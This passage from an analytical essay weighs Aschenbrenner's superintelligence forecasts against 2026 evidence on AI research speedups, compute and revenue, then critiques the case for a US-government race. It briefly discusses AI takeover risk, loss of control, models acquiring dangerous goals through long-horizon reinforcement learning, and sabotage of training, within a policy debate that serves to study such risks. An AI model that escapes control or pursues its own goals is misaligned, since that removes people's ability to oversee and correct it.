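Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, points out that 8 times as much code produces less than 8 times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. For example, if code and everything else matter equally, and a researcher produces 8 times as much code but no more of anything else, research output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. These results assume that a line of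 code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI writes longer code for the same job, or code nobody would have bothered to write by hand, the gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

Surveys have weaknesses too. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned what exactly staff had been asked in an earlier survey at Anthropic and how long they had spent on their answers. People probably aren't very good at judging how long their work would have taken without AI. They can also easily count the experiments that AI made possible and forget that many were low priority. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them.

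Still, Aschenbrenner forecast that work would be only 1.5 to 2 times faster at this stage. Kwa's and Cotra's estimates and the staff polls are all higher, and only the lowest of METR's alternative analyses would put the speedup below that range. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic has passed the top row of the timetable and is approaching the next, where progress itself is more than 3 times as fast. The timetable seems to have been too slow for this stage, at least for one leading lab.

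### Longer tasks, but weak judgment

METR's benchmark results apply to tasks with a clear goal and an answer that someone can grade. An AI researcher also has to decide what is worth trying. METR's next report, on November 20, covered both kinds of work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

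Aschenbrenner expected models to go from a few minutes of coherent work to weeks or months. A 27-hour horizon is between three and four working days. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass a 40-hour week in early 2027 and a working month around September 2027. This is roughly on his schedule, but only for checkable tasks, and models fail half of them. The measurements also get less reliable as tasks get longer. For example, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

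Models did much worse at tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its employees found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is skeptical of a fast takeoff, welcomed the more creative tests. He said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, and he added that a fuller understanding would need much more research.

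Models can't practice judgment as easily as coding, because nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. Judgment could be the long tail that Aschenbrenner described, a skill that lags far behind coding and holds back full automation. His timetable allows for blind spots in 2026/27. But to meet its next milestone on time, models have to go from designing no useful evaluations to doing more than 90% of a researcher's job by 2027/28.

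### How forecasters responded

The acceleration surprised several professional forecasters of AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, and thought people who were should ask what they had missed. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires AI to have plausibly doubled the fastest pace the company had sustained before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors this fall that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

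The biggest change came from the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described a similar intelligence explosion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI alone speeds up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. That is five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

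All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has the shortest timelines in the group, previously put a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

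Their date for a superhuman AI researcher depends a good deal on the method. If progress continues at its recent pace, they expect one by the end of 2027. They get mid-2028 when they extrapolate the speedup that Anthropic's staff have reported. Their earliest date, February 2027, is the median of the runs of their detailed model in which AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast. That model had just failed to predict the acceleration, so its date probably deserves less weight than those from the simpler methods.

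In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he thinks the evidence points strongly to earlier automation of AI research, because AI already speeds up research more than he expected and is itself improving faster. He is less sure that progress will keep accelerating after that. METR's findings count against the view that extra labor barely helps without extra compute, but they don't test the more moderate view that a shortage of compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. He concludes that an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable" and that things "could still go either way". METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones.

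Others have moved closer to Aschenbrenner's dates. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. But many of these changes were made in response to the same METR assessment, so they show how seriously well-informed people take it and add little independent evidence that it's right.

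### Data centers and revenue

Aschenbrenner's forecast also depends on having enough chips and the money to buy them. He expected training clusters to be nearly 3 OOMs larger by 2027. The earlier estimates of GPT-4-scale training runs allow a rough check. GPT-4 took about three months to train, so the largest data center of 2025, which could do 20 such runs a month, had at least 60 times the capacity of GPT-4's original cluster, or 1.8 OOMs more. Microsoft's site is expected to be able to do 225 runs a month by the end of 2027, which would be about 675 times the capacity, or 2.8 OOMs more. If Microsoft finishes the site on time, the increase will be very close to what he forecast.

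Revenue has grown fast enough to support this kind of spending. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. That is about 15-fold over the two years, close to the 17-fold growth in OpenAI's computing power over the same period. In the part of 2026 that Todd covers, revenue was growing 8-fold a year. Much of this growth comes from Anthropic, whose revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI.

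This doesn't mean that the companies make a profit or that growth can continue at this rate. At 8-fold a year, revenue would rise more than 500-fold in three years, and the size of the economy would limit it well before 2030. So far, though, a lack of customers hasn't ended the build-out early, as it could have.

### What Aschenbrenner predicts now

Aschenbrenner updated his forecast in a November 24, 2026 letter to investors in his hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. He expects two to six years' worth of AI progress in 2027, with a median of about three, and "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. A stock analyst posted the letter online, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026).

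These dates are very close to the ones he gave in 2024. His slower timetable has about the same pace for 2027/28, three years of progress in one, if he is measuring against the pace before AI began to help. Superintelligence in 2028 matches his faster version, in which it arrives a year after AGI, and is at the early end of the slower one. After two and a half years he has not pushed the forecast back, and he is more definite about the date than when he wrote "by the end of the decade". For the new dates to hold, progress would still have to go from about twice the earlier pace in late 2026 to about three times in 2027, and then accelerate much more in 2028.

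Aschenbrenner has a large financial interest in the forecast. His fund is betting on Anthropic and on robots, and he tells investors that most of today's companies will lose their value on the way to superintelligence. If investors believe him, they are more likely to stay with the fund and to value its holdings highly. He was also writing just after a terrible quarter, which gave him a strong reason to sound confident. These incentives don't make the forecast wrong, and he made much the same one in 2024, before the fund had a record to defend.

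The fund's results are also weak evidence about the forecast. It lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, so at the end of June it must have been worth about 5.4 times its value at the start of the year. The evidence about AI changed far less than that between June and September. Most of the loss came in July, when the fund's bets on AI stocks, made partly with borrowed money, lost money and it sold most of its public portfolio to the investment firm Citadel.

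Borrowing magnifies gains and losses. An investor who borrows two dollars for every dollar of their own loses 60% of their own money when prices fall by 20%, even if prices recover a month later. Returns also depend on what other investors already expect. AI stocks could fall while AI advances on schedule, because buyers had paid too much for them. The fund could also profit from a bubble even if superintelligence never arrives.

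## Does the forecast justify a government-led race to superintelligence?

Aschenbrenner draws a political conclusion from his forecast. If superintelligence is only a few years away, he thinks the US government will take charge of building it, and that it should. His argument runs through most of chapter III and all of chapter IV:

1. Superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage.
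2. Progress will be so fast that a lead of a year or two, or perhaps a few months, will settle who that is.
3. Security at American labs is so weak that China can steal the lead.
4. The same speed leaves little time to make superintelligence safe, so the leader needs a margin that it can afford to spend on safety.
5. Only a government can protect the secrets, coordinate the labs and command something so powerful, so by 2027 or 2028 it will run The Project.

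In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, but he also calls The Project "the only sane" option. The US government could launch The Project even if it were bad policy, so the prediction and the recommendation need different evidence.

### Would a short lead decide a war?

Aschenbrenner's main example, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the US-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks superintelligence could fit a century of progress in military technology into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. Such a lead might even defeat nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage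 them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

But a lab that is ahead in AI research has only better designs, whereas the coalition had already built its better weapons and trained soldiers to use them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites skeptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. One of them, the political scientist James Fearon, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. A commenter on the forum essay *Against Aschenbrenner* accepts that AI could affect nuclear deterrence, but doubts that such small drones could carry big enough batteries.

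Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to speed up production over a period of years. To argue that a lead of only months could be decisive, he relies on superhuman hacking, smaller drone swarms and new bioweapons, and he says only that this is plausible. His case is much stronger for a lead of several years. Even a false belief in a decisive lead could be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike, justified or not, could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

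### Can China steal or build its way level?

*Lock Down the Labs* discusses how spies might steal a finished model's weights or the algorithmic secrets, meaning the methods for building it. The weights are a large file of numbers, and a thief who copied those of an automated researcher could start their own intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner thought protecting the secrets was more urgent in 2024 because labs were working out how to get past the shortage of training data. He estimated that the secrets could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, and predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

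Aschenbrenner was right that security at AI labs was poor. Google DeepMind placed itself at level 0 on a scale where stopping North Korea takes level 3. According to a US indictment, a Google employee stole AI code by pasting it into Apple Notes and exporting it as PDFs. More recently, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most labs at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, and estimated that reaching level 5, which is needed to stop the most capable states, could take five years of research. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a task force of about 40 people that hopes to make level 5 possible within three years.

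It is harder to know whether China has stolen the most important secrets. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab, but outsiders can't check this. At least one major breakthrough spread more openly when the Chinese lab DeepSeek published a reasoning model and its training method in January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced a similar model, its first of the kind. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Guards and security clearances do little to stop this kind of copying, which requires only access to a product the lab sells.

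Aschenbrenner also expected China to be able to build bigger clusters than the US. He thought its chips were good enough, and that the main constraint would be electricity, which China adds much faster. So far China has not outbuilt the US, and chips have been a bigger problem than electricity. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate a 14-fold gap is more than a year and a half of growth. Comparing single sites doesn't measure a whole country's compute, though, and the best Chinese models are only some months behind.

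Better security doesn't necessarily require The Project. Aschenbrenner cites an expert who thought even a private crash program would probably fail against an all-out Chinese effort. He also argues that no lab wants to work 10% more slowly than its competitors, although the country would gain if all of them did. These are good reasons for the government to set rules, vet staff and help guard data centers. It could do all of that without merging the labs, and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* recommends a public-private partnership. Strict security would also slow safety research a lot, according to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*.

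### What is the lead for?

Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly to allow time for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, he calls aligning superintelligence an unsolved but solvable problem. In 2024 labs mostly relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model give more answers like the highly rated ones. The method stops working when people can't judge the answers. If a model writes a million lines of code in a language it invented, a rater can't tell whether the code has a security hole.

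Aschenbrenner's plan for alignment is to "muddle through". Researchers would start by aligning models only somewhat smarter than themselves. They should be able to supervise these models because checking work takes less skill than doing it, and AI assistants can point out suspicious parts. Models that learn honesty on problems people understand may also be honest on harder ones. Aschenbrenner helped to test a version of this idea at OpenAI, using a small model to supervise a bigger one. The bigger model did better than its supervisor but fell short of its full ability. He also hopes that researchers can build lie detectors for AI and read the models' written reasoning. Once researchers trusted these models, they would put millions of them to work on aligning the next generation.

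He is much more worried about that next step. Within a year, models could go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman, with unfamiliar designs and reasoning that nobody can read. The first serious failure might be a catastrophe. A lab might need to stop for six months to do more safety work, which would use up a quarter of a two-year lead but leave a country with a two-month lead four months behind.

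Aschenbrenner's plan conflicts with his forecast because it would delay training that his timeline depends on. He advises labs to put off long-horizon reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of long tasks, because it could give models dangerous goals of their own. But he also expects reinforcement learning to produce the agents that automate AI research.

OpenAI's own attempt at the plan ended when its Superalignment team collapsed. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, the team had wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The article adds that companies still struggle to make models reliably follow instructions.

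### What if nobody can control it?

*The Hopium Wars*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, responds to the "entente" strategy of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in which democracies use a lead in AI to gain military superiority and then offer to share the benefits. Aschenbrenner's plan for a democratic coalition is very similar. Tegmark thinks companies will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He calls the entente strategy a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes. He would allow AI tools that people can control, but hold back AGI until its developers could show that the risk was tiny, as regulators require for nuclear reactors.

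In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call losing control of AI "highly likely and the default" if people start a full-speed intelligence explosion with existing safeguards. They fear that officials would accept a risk of 10% or more to avoid falling behind a rival. When Manhattan Project scientists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit on acceptable risk at three in a million.

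Pessimists also doubt that a government could carry out Aschenbrenner's plan. The plan would need several breakthroughs within a few years, in a field where progress has been slow, and a bureaucracy able to recognize them. A ban would need much less scientific skill, and governments often ban dangerous things.

Aschenbrenner replies that a treaty wouldn't hold. In the 1980s the US and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead on superintelligence is decisive, a cheater could win everything. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a voluntary pause would fail without a way to verify it. *Against Aschenbrenner* answers that a superintelligence project would be hard to hide because it is so expensive, and that countries can negotiate more easily before any of them has superintelligence.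 The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed partly because the US already had the bomb.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the race also make it self-defeating, since they imply a high risk of war, loss of control and damage to democracy. It also argues that the countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do better by racing whatever the other did. In a trust dilemma, each would rather that both held back, and races only because it doubts that the other will.

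Whether the US should race depends heavily on q, the probability of losing control of superintelligence. Suppose that China holds back and the US goes ahead, gaining dominance if it keeps control. If losing control is nine times as bad as dominance is good, compared with the status quo, then going ahead is worthwhile only if q is below 10%. The nine is arbitrary, but people who agree about the stakes can still disagree about racing because one puts q at 5% and another at 50%. If China won't hold back, the US can't preserve the status quo by holding back itself. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence could last for billions of years, and someone who shares that fear may accept a much higher q.

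### Does calling it a race help to start one?

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner is helping to create the race he predicts. It draws on a 2023 thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied ten threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons and climate change. Sears found that great powers tend to fail to deal with a shared threat when they treat it as a matter of national security. Aschenbrenner's series uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" only 6 times, by the critique's count. The critique also doubts that officials who believed they were in a race would use their lead to work on safety. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after the German bomb effort had failed.

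Aschenbrenner would probably answer that China's leaders can see AI companies' revenue and data centers for themselves. But his series seems to have had some influence. *America's Superintelligence Project* says the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence reached the mainstream when he published the series. Later in 2024, a US congressional commission on China formally recommended such a project.

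Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, even though President Trump was declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" More than two years of American talk about a race had not clearly started a Chinese one, and neither had the rapid AI progress that Aschenbrenner expected to spur China into action. The US may therefore have more time to negotiate than he assumed.

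### Would rivals sabotage The Project?

Hendrycks and colleagues think China would attack an American superintelligence project before it could succeed, because the US could use the AI to dominate China or lose control of it and endanger China anyway. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training of a model, then openly attack cooling systems or power plants, and finally bomb the data centers. Building the data centers underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it wouldn't stop hackers or disloyal staff.

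Aschenbrenner admits in a footnote that countries will have a big incentive to disable each other's clusters. He would respond by offering China a deal once the US is clearly going to win, in which the US would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the benefits. But the incentive to attack is strongest before that point, while an attack could still change the result. Dubach writes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner also wants nuclear deterrence to protect US data centers. That might prevent a missile strike, but it would be less useful against hidden sabotage. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the US might not know it had been attacked.

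This objection also applies to private labs, whose data centers are just as exposed. But a government project would be a more obvious target because its purpose would be clear. The theory assumes that China would find out in time and would risk war to stop the project, and nobody can be sure of either.

### Which objections depend on a slower timeline?

Most of these critics could accept Aschenbrenner's dates. Tegmark says the exact timing is irrelevant to his argument. Hendrycks and colleagues take seriously the possibility of a decade of AI progress in a year, and Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. Faster progress strengthens their objections because it leaves less time to solve alignment or calm a rival. The main exception is the hope for a treaty. *Against Aschenbrenner* admits some sympathy for the view that his timeline is too short to negotiate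 one.

Other critics dispute the dates. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) argues that the case for AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* compares predictions of a godlike machine in 2027 to religious prophecy. The acceleration METR measured in 2026 weakens this kind of objection most. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, thinks both that the short timelines were wrong and that warnings about them sped up the race anyway.

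### What has the government done so far?

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027. The leading labs would then more or less voluntarily merge, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He didn't think this required nationalizing the labs, which might instead work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government.

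The national security state has become involved. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that on October 4 the president created an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. But less than three weeks earlier, Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In November, Bloomberg reported that Trump told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

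The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about who should command powerful AI, a question at the center of chapter IV. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a California court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

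The government's position resembles Aschenbrenner's view that no chief executive should have the final say over such a weapon. But the Pentagon is pushing away one of the labs that The Project would need most, which is almost the opposite of a merger. The case also tests Aschenbrenner's trust in the government's chain of command, because he relies on courts and other checks to prevent abuse, and the courts have disagreed with each other here.

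Aschenbrenner praised the US export controls on chips to China as "incredibly prescient", but the US has since loosened them. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China.

The New Atlantis describes Project Stargate, a huge data-center program, as a step toward the new Manhattan Project. Stargate's committed investment is about $100 billion a year, or 0.4% of US GDP, the same share as the Manhattan and Apollo projects at their peaks. But it isn't a national project, because private companies are leading the build-out and still compete with each other.

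The Project could still begin on time, because Aschenbrenner's window runs through 2028. He also predicted that the government would be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb. The government set up a uranium committee after Einstein's letter in 1939 but didn't start a full-scale effort until December 1941. If the October task force is equivalent to that committee, a similar delay would put the start of The Project near the end of 2028, the year he now expects superintelligence.
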